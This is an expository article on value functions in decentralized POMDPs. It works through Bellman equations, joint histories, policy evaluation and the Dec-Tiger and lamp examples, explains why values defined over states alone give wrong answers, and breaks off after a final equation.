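# Optimal value functions in Dec-POMDPs and why they are defined over joint histories rather than states

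## The decision problem and what each agent knows

A decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) models a team of agents, such as robots, network routers or sensors, that share one reward but each act on their own information. No agent sees the true state of the environment or what the others have observed or done. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013), which first appeared in 2000, introduced the model under this name. Its motivating examples include two robots that push a box together and lose working time whenever they stop to exchange messages, and several spacecraft on a joint mission.

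Solving a Dec-POMDP means finding a plan for every agent that makes the team's expected total reward as high as possible. For a single decision-maker, the standard tool is a value function, which assigns to each situation the best expected total reward still attainable from there. The agent can then choose well by looking only one step ahead. An agent that sees everything can treat the state of the environment as its situation, but the members of a team have each seen something different, so it is much less clear what the value function should take as its input. In *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011) found that most planning algorithms searched directly through policies and that a proper theory of value functions for these problems did not yet exist.

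### One decision-maker

The Dec-POMDP extends two older models with a single agent. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent sees the current state $s$, picks an action $a$, collects a reward $R(s,a)$ and lands in a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. These quantities depend on the present state and action alone; knowing how the environment got there would not change them. This is the Markov property. If the problem lasts $h$ stages, numbered 0 to $h-1$, the best total reward attainable from state $s$ at stage $t$ satisfies the Bellman equation:

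$$V_t^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}^*(s') \Big], \qquad V_h^*(s) = 0.$$

The computation starts at the last stage, where the best action is the one with the largest immediate reward, and works backward. At each earlier stage, back to stage 0, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the average of the values just computed for the next stage. This also gives the optimal policy, which is to take the action with the highest value in each state.

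The Markov property allows one number per state to summarize expected future reward. The agent's ability to observe the state matters just as much, because the equation picks a best action for each state, and an agent can follow such a plan only if it can tell the states apart.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) takes that ability away. The agent receives only an observation $o$, with a probability $O(o \mid a,s')$ that depends on the action just taken and the state it led to. Acting on the single most likely state is not good enough in general, because an agent that is lost ought sometimes to ask for directions. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, therefore have the agent maintain a belief $b$, a probability distribution over states, and update it by Bayes' rule after each action and observation:

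$$b^{a,o}(s') = \frac{O(o \mid a,s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}{P(o \mid b,a)}.$$

The belief is a sufficient statistic for the agent's past: once the agent has it, no further detail about earlier actions and observations would sharpen its estimate of the state or raise its expected reward. Beliefs therefore follow a Markov process of their own, and the Bellman equation returns with $b$ in the place of $s$:

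$$V_t^*(b) = \max_a \Big[ \sum_s b(s) R(s,a) + \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\, V_{t+1}^*(b^{a,o}) \Big].$$

If the belief comes from a correct model, $b(s)$ is the true probability of being in $s$ given what the agent has seen, so the reward term is the true expected reward. Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge that the term looks odd, because the agent seems to be rewarded merely for believing that it is in a good state.

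So the POMDP equation works for the same reason as the MDP equation. A single decision-maker has access to a Markovian signal (the state or the belief) and chooses the entire action based on it.

### Several agents, one reward

Oliehoek and colleagues define a Dec-POMDP by nine components. The right-hand column of the table lists them for Dec-Tiger, a small benchmark in which two agents face two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure.

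| Component | Meaning | In Dec-Tiger |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ | Number of agents | 2 |
| $S$ | Finite set of states | Tiger left, tiger right |
| $A$ | Joint actions $a = \langle a_1,\dots,a_n \rangle$, one action per agent | Each agent listens, opens left or opens right: 9 joint actions |
| $P(s' \mid s,a)$ | Transition function | The tiger stays put if both listen |
| $R(s,a)$ | Reward, shared by the whole team | From −101 to +20 |
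| $\Omega$ | Joint observations $o = \langle o_1,\dots,o_n \rangle$, one per agent | Each agent hears the tiger left or right: 4 joint observations |
| $O(o \mid a,s')$ | Observation function | Each agent hears correctly with probability 0.85 if both listen |
| $h$ | Horizon, the number of stages | Chosen by the experimenter |
| $b_0$ | Starting distribution over states | One half for each door |

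Papers differ in the details of the model. Bernstein and colleagues start from a fixed state and let an agent's available actions depend on its latest observation. Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, study large teams of interchangeable agents. They let observations depend on the state alone and note that this makes the problem no easier to solve. With one agent, the model is a POMDP. If every agent's own observation identifies the state, the problem is an MDP with several actors, and the team can plan for it as an MDP. If only the pooled observations identify the state, the problem is a Dec-MDP, and each agent still has only a partial view of the state.

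At each stage $t$, the environment is in state $s_t$ and emits a joint observation $o_t$, of which agent $i$ receives only its own part $o_{i,t}$. All agents then act at once, without seeing one another's choices. The team earns $R(s_t,a_t)$, and the environment moves to $s_{t+1}$. Oliehoek and colleagues leave the observation at stage 0 empty, so the agents first act knowing only $b_0$. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) instead draws an initial observation from the starting state, which is the convention to use when an agent should see something before it first acts.

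The agents do not see the rewards, because a reward may carry information about the state and, in this model, agents learn during execution only through their observations. Planning needs only expected rewards, which the model already specifies. The team aims to maximize the expected sum of $R(s_t,a_t)$ over stages 0 to $h-1$.

### The rules of Dec-Tiger

Nair, Tambe and colleagues, in *Taming Decentralized POMDPs*, built Dec-Tiger out of an older problem with a single agent. The rewards are these:

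| Joint action | Team reward |
|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the treasure door | +20 |
| Both open the tiger door | −50 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other opens the tiger door | −100 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | +9 |
| One opens the tiger door, the other listens | −101 |

Opening the treasure door together earns more than twice the reward of opening it alone, and opening the wrong door together brings about half the penalty of opening it alone. Agreement is hard to arrange because the two agents' hearing errors are independent. After one round of listening, both hear correctly with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, both hear incorrectly with probability 0.0225, and they hear opposite things with probability 0.255.

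When either agent opens a door, the problem resets: the tiger is placed behind the left or right door with equal probability, both agents hear a "left" or "right" that carries no information about its location, and the episode continues. An agent that was listening while its partner opened a door cannot tell that the problem has reset, and neither agent notices even a tiger attack. Oliehoek and colleagues concede that it would be more natural to end the episode once a door is opened, or to let the agents observe what they found. Hiding the rewards matters because a listening agent that saw the team earn +9 instead of −2 would know that its partner had opened a door and that its own earlier observations were now worthless.

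### Planning together, acting apart

The usual assumption is that a central planner chooses all the agents' plans before execution begins. Bernstein and colleagues call this centralized planning for distributed agents. The planner has the complete model, including every probability, every reward and the starting distribution, and gives each agent a plan. During execution there is no further coordination, and each agent follows its plan using only its own past actions and observations.

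The agents thus share a good deal of knowledge, but none of it is about what happens at run time. Nair and colleagues note that the agents know each other's policies but not each other's run-time observations and actions. In Dec-Tiger, an agent can work out that its partner would now be opening the right-hand door if the partner had heard "left" twice, but it cannot find out whether the partner did.

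Communication could close this gap, and a planner can model it by treating sending a message as an action with its own penalty and receiving one as an observation. If the agents could share all their observations instantly and without penalty, the team would become a single decision-maker solving a POMDP. Sharing would still not reveal the state, since the two agents in Dec-Tiger may find that their observations conflict, so decentralization is a difficulty in addition to partial observability.

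### Histories and policies

What an agent has to go on at stage $t$ is its individual history $\theta_{i,t}$, the sequence of its own observations and actions so far. At stage 0 this is only the initial observation, $\theta_{i,0} = (o_{i,0})$. Every later stage appends the agent's latest action and the observation that followed it:

$$\theta_{i,t+1} = (\theta_{i,t},\, a_{i,t},\, o_{i,t+1}).$$

The joint history $\theta_t = \langle \theta_{1,t}, \dots, \theta_{n,t} \rangle$ consists of the individual histories of all agents. It leaves out the states, which the agents don't observe, and no single agent sees it during execution. The planner can still reason about every joint history that might occur. There are many of them. In Dec-Tiger, each agent has three actions and two observations, so by stage 2 it has 6 × 6 = 36 possible individual histories, and the two agents have 36 × 36 = 1,296 possible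 joint histories.

A policy $\pi_i$ specifies what agent $i$ does after each of its histories, and a joint policy $\pi = \langle \pi_1,\dots,\pi_n \rangle$ consists of one policy per agent. The part of $\pi_i$ that applies at stage $t$ is the decision rule $\delta_{i,t}$, and a joint decision rule $\delta_t$ consists of one such rule per agent. The joint decision rules for all stages before $t$ make up the past joint policy.

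A deterministic policy assigns exactly one action to each history. It can depend on observations alone, because an agent that knows its own policy can work out its past actions from what it observed. In Dec-Tiger, this reduces the 36 histories at stage 2 to four observation sequences. A stochastic policy instead assigns each history a probability distribution over actions, so the agent might have reached the same observations through different actions. Observations alone may therefore not be enough for such policies, as *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) notes.

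Randomizing does not improve the best value agents can achieve over a finite horizon. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that at least one optimal joint policy is deterministic. Intuitively, the agents could flip all their coins before the start, so the value of a randomized joint policy is an average over the deterministic joint policies that the coins might select. One of those policies must do at least as well as the average. The planner therefore needs to search only a finite set of joint policies, although its size grows doubly exponentially with the horizon.

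A joint policy assigns a joint action to every joint history, but the agents can carry out only some such assignments. Suppose both agents in Dec-Tiger have listened once. If both heard "left", the tiger is behind the left door with probability 0.97; if they heard different things, the probability is one half. A controller that saw both observations could open the right-hand door in the first case and keep listening in the second. The agents cannot do this, because agent 1, having heard "left", must act the same way whatever agent 2 heard. It knows only that there is a 0.745 probability that agent 2 also heard "left".

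The agents cannot use the POMDP method directly. The planner can compute a joint belief, the distribution over states given a joint history, with the same Bayesian update as in a POMDP. But the update requires every agent's actions and observations, so no agent can perform it while acting. A private belief about the state would not be enough either, because an agent must also predict its partners' actions, which depend on what they have observed.

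### The lamp problem

Dec-Tiger takes some arithmetic even at short horizons. A smaller problem isolates how an agent's action can inform a partner as well as change the world. A hidden bit is 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. At stage 0, agent 1 sees the bit and either leaves a lamp off or turns it on. Turning it on reduces the team's reward by 0.1. At stage 1, agent 2 sees only the lamp and guesses the bit. The team earns 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise.

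This is a Dec-POMDP with two agents and a horizon of 2. The state consists of the bit and the lamp's setting, and the lamp is initially off. Agent 1 needs an initial observation because it sees the bit before it acts. Agent 2 has nothing to do at stage 0, and agent 1 has nothing to do at stage 1.

Control theorists have long studied this kind of interaction, usually under the name signaling. *On Optimal Causal Coding of Partially Observed Markov Sources* (2010) uses the term for decision-makers with a common goal but different information who communicate through their control actions. *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* (2010) describes signaling as one controller communicating with another by changing the state of the system. It also reports control theorist John Doyle's objection that a toy problem that forbids a communication channel may be artificially hard, because engineers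 can often just install one. This objection applies less to the lamp problem, because the lamp is in effect a channel with a penalty for using it, and the team has to decide whether and how to use it.

Agent 1 has four deterministic decision rules, since it can leave the lamp off or turn it on for each value of the bit. Agent 2 also has four, since it can guess 0 or 1 for each setting of the lamp, so there are sixteen deterministic joint policies. A lit lamp indicates a 1 if agent 1 lights it only for a 1, a 0 if agent 1 lights it only for a 0, and nothing about the bit if agent 1 always lights it. Agent 2 can interpret the lamp only because the two agents agreed on agent 1's rule in advance.

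## Computing the value of a given joint policy

To choose among the sixteen joint policies for the lamp problem, the planner has to know what each one is worth. The value of a joint policy $\pi$ is the expected total reward when the agents follow it from the starting distribution:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1} R(s_t,a_t)\ \Big|\ \pi, b_0\Big].$$

Oliehoek and colleagues give two ways to compute the value of a joint policy. One adds up the expected reward of each stage, starting from stage 0. The other works backward from the last stage, as in an MDP. Both have to track the state and the joint history together, because the reward depends on the state and the agents' actions depend on their histories.

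### Working forward

Write $\Pr(s_t,\theta_t \mid \pi)$ for the probability that, at stage $t$, the environment is in state $s_t$ and the agents have gone through joint history $\theta_t$. The value is then a sum over stages, states and joint histories:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{h-1} \sum_{s_t} \sum_{\theta_t} \Pr(s_t,\theta_t \mid \pi) \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \theta_t)\, R(s_t,a).$$

Here $\pi(a \mid \theta_t)$ is the probability that the agents take joint action $a$ after $\theta_t$. Each agent chooses using only its own history, so this probability is the product of the individual probabilities $\pi_i(a_i \mid \theta_{i,t})$. For a deterministic policy, the inner sum is the reward for the joint action the policy prescribes.

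The weights come from a recursion. At stage 0, $\Pr(s_0,\theta_0)$ is $b_0(s_0)$ times the probability of the initial joint observation in $s_0$, or simply $b_0(s_0)$ if that observation is empty. Suppose the weights for stage $t$ are known, and take a longer history $\theta_{t+1} = (\theta_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$. For the team to arrive there in state $s_{t+1}$, it must have been at $\theta_t$ in some state $s_t$, the agents must have chosen $a_t$, the environment must have moved to $s_{t+1}$, and the agents must have received $o_{t+1}$. Multiplying these probabilities and summing over the unknown $s_t$ gives

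$$\Pr(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1} \mid \pi) = \sum_{s_t} \Pr(s_t,\theta_t \mid \pi)\, \pi(a_t \mid \theta_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)\, O(o_{t+1} \mid a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

We don't need to sum over earlier histories, because $\theta_{t+1}$ contains $\theta_t$ and so has only one predecessor. Summing the result over states gives $\Pr(\theta_t \mid \pi)$, the probability of reaching the joint history $\theta_t$ under $\pi$. The distribution over pairs of state and joint history is called the occupancy state, and it can serve as the "state" for planning.

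In one joint policy for the lamp problem, agent 1 lights the lamp only when the bit is 1, and agent 2 guesses 1 only when the lamp is on. The bit is 1 with probability 0.4, so the expected reward at stage 0 is −0.04. At stage 1, the bit is 0 and the lamp is off with probability 0.6, and the bit is 1 and the lamp is on with probability 0.4. Agent 2 guesses correctly in both cases, so the expected reward at this stage is 1, and the value of the joint policy is −0.04 + 1 = 0.96.

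### Separating the environment from the policy

The action probability $\pi(a_t \mid \theta_t)$ in the recursion does not depend on $s_t$, so it can move outside the sum. Doing this at every stage splits the weight into two parts:

$$\Pr(s_t,\theta_t \mid \pi) = \underbrace{\psi(s_t,\theta_t)}_{\text{environment}}\ \prod_{i=1}^{n} \underbrace{\prod_{k=0}^{t-1} \pi_i(a_{i,k} \mid \theta_{i,k})}_{\text{agent } i}.$$

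The environment part $\psi$ follows the same recursion with the action probabilities left out:

$$\psi(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}) = \sum_{s_t} \psi(s_t,\theta_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)\, O(o_{t+1} \mid a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

Summed over states, $\psi$ is the probability of the observations in the history if the agents were certain to take the actions in it. *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (Aras and Dutech, 2014) builds its reformulation of the whole problem on this split. The planner can compute $\psi$ once from the model and reuse it for every joint policy. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (Aras, Dutech and Charpillet, 2007) had already used the same property to give each joint sequence of actions and observations a value that does not depend on the policy.

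The split also explains why the joint belief does not depend on the policy. To condition on $\theta_t$, the planner divides $\Pr(s_t,\theta_t \mid \pi)$ by its sum over states, and the agents' factors cancel. Two joint policies may reach a history with different probabilities, but if both can reach it, each state has the same probability given that history under both.

For a deterministic policy, every action probability is 0 or 1, so each agent's factor is 1 if the policy prescribes every action in the agent's history, making the two consistent, and 0 otherwise. *Information Gathering in Decentralized POMDPs by Policy Graph Improvement* (2019) defines a history as consistent with a policy if running the policy could have produced it. In Dec-Tiger, each deterministic joint policy is consistent with only 16 of the 1,296 joint histories at stage 2.

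The agents' factors multiply, but their histories can still be dependent. *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (Phan, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Dec-Tiger. After one round of listening, agent 1 has heard "left" with probability 0.5 and agent 2 has heard "right" with probability 0.5. The probability of both is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275, about half of the 0.25 that independence would give. The agents tend to hear the same sound because they are listening to the same tiger, and $\psi$ captures all of this dependence.

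Phan and colleagues call the reach probability the "recurrence" of the agents. The word refers to the recursion that computes this probability, and also echoes the recurrent neural networks that their agents use as memory. It is unrelated to recurrence in a Markov chain, where the chain is certain to return to a recurrent state. A joint history never recurs in that sense because it grows at every stage. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) also uses "recurrence" to mean a recursion.

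### Working backward

The backward method assigns a value to each pair of state and joint history, namely the expected reward from that stage on. With $V_h^\pi = 0$,

$$V_t^\pi(s,\theta) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \theta) \Big[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{o} O(o \mid a,s')\, V_{t+1}^\pi\big(s',(\theta,a,o)\big) \Big].$$

Averaging the stage-0 values over starting states and any initial observations gives $V(\pi)$. The state determines what the environment is likely to do next, and the joint history determines what the agents will do. If the policy is deterministic, observation histories are enough to determine the agents' actions.

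*Dependency Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability* (2019) calls this recursion the Bellman equation of a Dec-POMDP. The name can mislead, because the equation contains no maximization and only computes the value of a joint policy that is already fixed. Maximizing over joint actions at each pair would let the agents act on the state and on one another's observations.

To see that the two methods agree, stop the forward sum at any stage $t$ and let the backward values account for the rest:

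$$\sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \mathbb{E}[R(s_k,a_k) \mid \pi] + \sum_{s_t,\theta_t} \Pr(s_t,\theta_t \mid \pi)\, V_t^\pi(s_t,\theta_t).$$

The expression reduces to the backward formula at $t=0$, where the first sum is empty, and to the forward formula at $t=h$, where the second sum is zero. It has the same value at every $t$ because expanding $V_t^\pi$ by its recursion gives the expression for $t+1$. The immediate rewards join the first sum, and the remaining terms are the stage-$(t+1)$ values, each multiplied by the weight that the forward recursion assigns to it.

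In this mixed form, the weights at stage $t$ depend only on the past joint policy, and the values at stage $t$ depend only on the agents' decisions from $t$ onward. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* notes that the value at a history depends on the policy only through its action probabilities on histories that extend it. A planner that changes the joint decision rule at one stage can therefore keep all the weights up to that stage and all the values after it.

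Sometimes it is convenient to have one value per joint history, as in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024). This is the average of the values over states, weighted by the joint belief:

$$V_t^\pi(\theta) = \sum_s b(s \mid \theta)\, V_t^\pi(s,\theta).$$

Aras and Dutech compute these averages directly, by updating the joint belief after every joint observation and carrying it along through the recursion.

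### Dec-Tiger over three stages

In one joint policy for Dec-Tiger with a horizon of 3, both agents listen at stages 0 and 1. At stage 2, an agent that has heard "left" twice opens the right-hand door, an agent that has heard "right" twice opens the left-hand door, and an agent that has heard one of each listens again.

Suppose the tiger is on the left. By symmetry, the other case gives the same numbers. Each agent hears two correct sounds with probability 0.85² = 0.7225 and opens the treasure door. It hears two wrong sounds with probability 0.15² = 0.0225 and opens the tiger door. With the remaining probability, 0.255, it hears one of each and listens. Given the tiger's position, the agents' errors are independent, so the probability of a pair of actions is the product of their individual probabilities. Where the two actions differ, the table entry is the sum over both ways of assigning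 them to the agents.

| Joint action at stage 2 | Probability | Reward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | 0.52200625 | +20 | 10.440125 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | 0.368475 | +9 | 3.316275 |
| Both listen | 0.065025 | −2 | −0.13005 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other the tiger door | 0.0325125 | −100 | −3.25125 |
| One opens the tiger door, the other listens | 0.011475 | −101 | −1.158975 |
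| Both open the tiger door | 0.00050625 | −50 | −0.0253125 |
| Total | 1 | | 9.1908125 |

The two listening stages each contribute −2, so the joint policy has value 9.1908 − 4 = 5.1908. This is the optimal value that Oliehoek and colleagues report for horizon 3, so no other joint policy has a higher value. Both agents find the treasure more than half the time. The largest loss comes from the 3% of cases in which they open different doors.

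The backward method reaches the same number through the values at stage 1, after each agent has heard one sound. If both heard correctly, each will hear correctly again with probability 0.85 and open the treasure door, and will otherwise listen. The expected reward at stage 2 is then 0.7225 × 20 + 0.255 × 9 + 0.0225 × (−2) = 16.70. Subtracting 2 for listening at stage 1 leaves 14.70. The same calculation gives −10.775 if one agent heard correctly and the other did not, and −30.325 if both heard wrongly. At stage 0 the value is therefore

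$$-2 + 0.7225 \times 14.70 + 0.255 \times (-10.775) + 0.0225 \times (-30.325) = 5.1908.$$

These intermediate values depend on the state as well as the joint history. After both agents hear "left", the expected future reward is 14.70 if the tiger is on the left and −30.325 if it is on the right. The joint belief puts probability 0.97 on the left, so the value of this joint history, averaged over the two states, is 13.34.

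A small change to a policy can greatly change its value. To illustrate what a policy looks like, Aras and Dutech use the same decision tree with the doors swapped, so that an agent that has heard the tiger twice on the left opens the left-hand door. If both agents followed this policy, they would lose 70.58 on average. The original joint policy is optimal for three stages, but if we add a fourth stage at which both agents always listen, it is worth 3.19, well below the 4.8 that Phan and colleagues quote as the optimum for horizon 4.

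### Why a deterministic joint policy is enough

The agents in this example never randomize, and some deterministic joint policy is always optimal. The split into environment and policy parts gives a way to remove the randomness from any joint policy without lowering its value. An agent that remembers its past reaches any given individual history at most once in an episode. If everything else in the joint policy is held fixed, the value is therefore linear in the probabilities of the agent's actions after that history. It is an average of what the team would get if the agent always took each action there, weighted by the probabilities of those actions.

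The agent can therefore put all its probability on the best action at that history without losing value. If the planner repeats this for every history of every agent, one at a time, the result is a deterministic joint policy at least as good as the original.

Suppose agent 1 in Dec-Tiger has heard "left" and then "right". If it listens, the team's expected reward at the last stage is 3.72, because its partner may well open the treasure door. If it opens the left-hand door, the expected reward is −42.32. Agent 1 has this history with probability 0.1275, so if it opens the door there with probability $q$ and otherwise listens, the joint policy has a value of about $5.19 - 5.87q$. This value is linear in $q$, so its maximum is at an endpoint, here $q=0$.

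Aras and Dutech make the argument geometrically. They represent an agent's policy by a weight for each of its histories, and the deterministic policies are the corners of the set of allowed weights. The value is linear in each agent's weights when the other agents' weights stay fixed, so it has a maximum where every agent's weights are at a corner. Aras and Dutech instead justify this step with a general rule that the maxima of non-concave functions lie at corners, which is too broad because such a function can peak in the interior.

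Improving a joint policy one history at a time may not lead to the best joint policy, because the team may reach a point where no single change helps but changing two agents' policies together would.

### The cost of an evaluation

At stage $t$, a deterministic joint policy has $|S| \times |\Omega|^t$ pairs of state and joint observation history, where $|\Omega|$ is the number of joint observations. In Dec-Tiger, there are 2 pairs at stage 0, 8 at stage 1 and 32 at stage 2, and the number quadruples with each further stage. According to Karabulut and Braun, evaluating a joint policy takes on the order of $|S| \times m^{nh}$ operations, where $m$ is the largest number of observations that any agent can receive, $n$ is the number of agents and $h$ is the horizon. The number of operations is exponential in both $n$ and $h$ even for a single joint policy, and a search has to evaluate many.

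A program that applies the backward recursion literally needs much more computation than this. The same pair of next state and extended history can follow from up to $|S|$ different states at the previous stage, and the program recomputes its value each time, so the duplication compounds with every stage. In Dec-Tiger with a horizon of 10, a function that follows every branch performs about 268 million evaluations at the last stage, which has only 524,288 distinct pairs. Oliehoek and colleagues therefore advise storing intermediate results. The forward method avoids the problem if it computes the whole distribution for one stage before moving to the next.

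Repeated structure in a policy can further reduce the computation. In the Dec-Tiger policy above, "left, right" and "right, left" lead to the same action, so the evaluator can merge them. *Information Gathering in Decentralized POMDPs by Policy Graph Improvement* represents policies as graphs in which several histories can lead to the same node. The probability of reaching a node is the sum of the probabilities of those histories, and the value depends only on the state and the agents' current nodes. With three nodes per agent at the last stage, Dec-Tiger needs 9 joint nodes instead of 16 joint observation histories. Aras and colleagues give a related recursion that replaces each agent's history with the remaining part of its policy tree.

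Evaluation can also take less computation when agents are interchangeable. If only the number of agents that receive each observation matters, and not which ones, the model can store counts instead of joint observations. Twelve agents with two possible observations have 4,096 joint observations but only 13 possible counts. Karabulut and Braun describe how counting makes the computation needed for evaluation polynomial in the number of agents, as long as the number of groups of interchangeable agents stays fixed and small.

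### Common mistakes

Weighting histories by their probabilities under a different joint policy can produce a plausible but wrong value. Suppose a planner evaluates the lamp policy from earlier but takes the stage-1 weights from a policy in which agent 1 never lights the lamp. The lamp is then always dark, agent 2 always guesses 0, and the computed expected reward for the guess is 0.6 instead of 1. Leaving out the policy part of the probabilities is also an error. The environment parts sum to 1 for each sequence of joint actions, so at stage 2 of Dec-Tiger they sum to 81 over all joint histories.

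Each factor in the reach probability must also weight each previous state by its probability under the joint belief. The formula that Phan and colleagues print sums over previous and next states but omits this weight. Taken literally, it gives the four joint observations after one round of listening in Dec-Tiger a total probability of 2. Including the weight brings the total back to 1.

A third mistake is to discard the state before averaging the reward over both positions of the tiger. An evaluator that keeps only the joint history and assumes the tiger is in its most likely position ignores most of the cases in which the agents were misled, so the Dec-Tiger policy appears to be worth 6.49.

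The sum can also count a reward more than once. Aras and Dutech assign each joint history the total expected reward of all its stages. One of their formulas adds up these totals over histories of every length, so it counts early rewards repeatedly and would give −0.81 for the Dec-Tiger policy. The optimization program they build from this formula sums only over full-length histories and gives the correct value of 5.19.

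## Why a value function over states gives the wrong answer

The backward method computes a value for every pair of state and joint history, and the number of joint histories grows exponentially with the horizon. The MDP method needs only one value per state at each stage. Dec-Tiger has two states, so if the MDP method worked for teams, a planner could solve it with two numbers per stage.

A value function over states gives the wrong answer because the agents cannot see the state and act on their histories instead. The environment does not cause the problem, since a Dec-POMDP's states have the Markov property.

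### One state has several values

In the optimal Dec-Tiger policy for three stages, each agent listens twice, then opens a door only if it heard the same sound both times. Suppose the tiger is on the left at stage 2. If both agents have heard "left" twice, they open the right-hand door and the team receives +20. If one has heard "left" twice and the other "right" twice, they open different doors and the team receives −100. With the same joint policy, state and stage, the team can receive any of the problem's six rewards.

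A single agent with a memory has the same difficulty. Two histories can lead to the same state and still produce different action probabilities (*Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, 2026). *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) gives the example of an agent that must reach a certain spot to observe something it needs later. The state may be the same before and after the visit, but the agent can expect more reward afterward.

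### An average over histories does not obey a recursion

One response is to average over the histories. For a fixed joint policy $\pi$, define

$$V_t^\pi(s) = \sum_{\theta} \Pr(\theta_t=\theta \mid s_t=s,\pi)\, V_t^\pi(s,\theta).$$

This is the correct expected future reward for someone who knows the policy, the stage and the state but not the history. With the tiger on the left at stage 2, it is 9.19 under the optimal policy.

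Unlike a state's value in an MDP, this number depends on what the agents did earlier. Suppose both agents open a door at stage 0, listen at stage 1 and then use the same decision rule as before at stage 2. The first sound is now uninformative, so each agent hears two correct sounds with probability 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 and two wrong ones with probability 0.075. The value of "tiger left" at stage 2 drops from 9.19 to −7.29, although the state and the agents' decision rule at that stage are unchanged.

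The averages also fail to satisfy a Bellman equation over states. Let $Q_t^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected reward from stage $t$ on, given that the state is $s$ and the agents take joint action $a$. Then

$$Q_t^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{\theta'} \Pr(\theta' \mid s,a,s',\pi)\, V_{t+1}^\pi(s',\theta').$$

A recursion over states would replace the inner sum with $V_{t+1}^\pi(s')$, which weights the same values by $\Pr(\theta' \mid s',\pi)$. To compare the two sets of weights, write the new history as $\theta'=(\theta,a,o)$:

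$$\Pr(\theta' \mid s,a,s',\pi) = O(o \mid a,s')\, \frac{\Pr(s,\theta \mid \pi)\,\pi(a \mid \theta)}{\sum_{\tilde\theta} \Pr(s,\tilde\theta \mid \pi)\,\pi(a \mid \tilde\theta)},$$

$$\Pr(\theta' \mid s',\pi) = O(o \mid a,s')\, \frac{\sum_{\hat s} P(s' \mid \hat s,a)\Pr(\hat s,\theta \mid \pi)\,\pi(a \mid \theta)}{\Pr(s_{t+1}=s' \mid \pi)}.$$

The weights in the upper line cover only histories that passed through state $s$ and joint action $a$. The weights in the lower line mix histories from all previous states and give positive probability to histories that contain other joint actions. The next state lacks the information that the previous state and joint action give about what the agents remember.

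A deliberately poor Dec-Tiger policy shows the size of the error. Both agents listen at stage 0. At stage 1, each opens the door on the side away from the sound, and at stage 2 it opens the same door again. Suppose that the tiger is on the left at stage 1 and both agents open the right-hand door. They earn +20, the tiger moves to a random door, and they open the right-hand door again for an average of −15, so the correct value is 5. The average over all histories at stage 2 is much lower:

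$$0.3725 \times 20 + 0.3725 \times (-50) + 0.255 \times (-100) = -36.675.$$

This average is the same for both positions of the tiger, so the recursion over states gives 20 − 36.675 = −16.675. But the average includes cases in which the agents heard different sounds and opened different doors, which cannot have happened if both agents have just opened the right-hand door.

These errors cancel if the planner weights each state and joint action by how often the policy produces them, because the recursion still predicts the next states with the right frequencies. The value of the joint policy as a whole is therefore correct. This is little help to a planner that has to compare individual actions, and computing these weights requires the agents' histories anyway.

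In problems without a fixed horizon, it is common to use one value per state for all stages. Baisero and Amato prove that such a value is generally not even well defined. Because a history has a definite length but a state can occur at any stage, the probability of a history given a state is undefined unless the stage is specified.

Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the undefined probability by using the overall frequency with which each joint action accompanies each state. They work through a version of Dec-Tiger in which opening a door ends the episode. Both agents listen twice and then open the more promising door, choosing at random if their own two sounds conflict. Opening the doors earns −12.175 on average. The agents listen on two of their three visits to a state, so the value $x$ of listening together satisfies

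$$x = -2 + \tfrac{2}{3}x + \tfrac{1}{3}(-12.175),$$

which gives the −18.175 that Lyu and colleagues report. The true values are −16.175 at the start and −14.175 after one round of listening, and no average of these can be −18.175. The equation describes agents that decide at random whether to go on listening, and such agents listen three times on average instead of twice.

Since $x$ is the same for both positions of the tiger, the estimate is the same for every belief about where the tiger is. But after both agents have heard "left" twice, listening once more and then opening the right-hand door is worth 17.93. Lyu and colleagues give 19.93, which leaves out the penalty of 2 for listening.

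Adding the stage to the state would fix this example. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* recommends the same step for models whose transition probabilities change over time. Adding the stage would not fix the example with the repeated doors, where histories of the same length lead to different actions.

### A separate best action for each state

So far the joint policy has been fixed. A planner looking for a good one might apply the MDP equation to joint actions:

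$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big[R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s')\Big].$$

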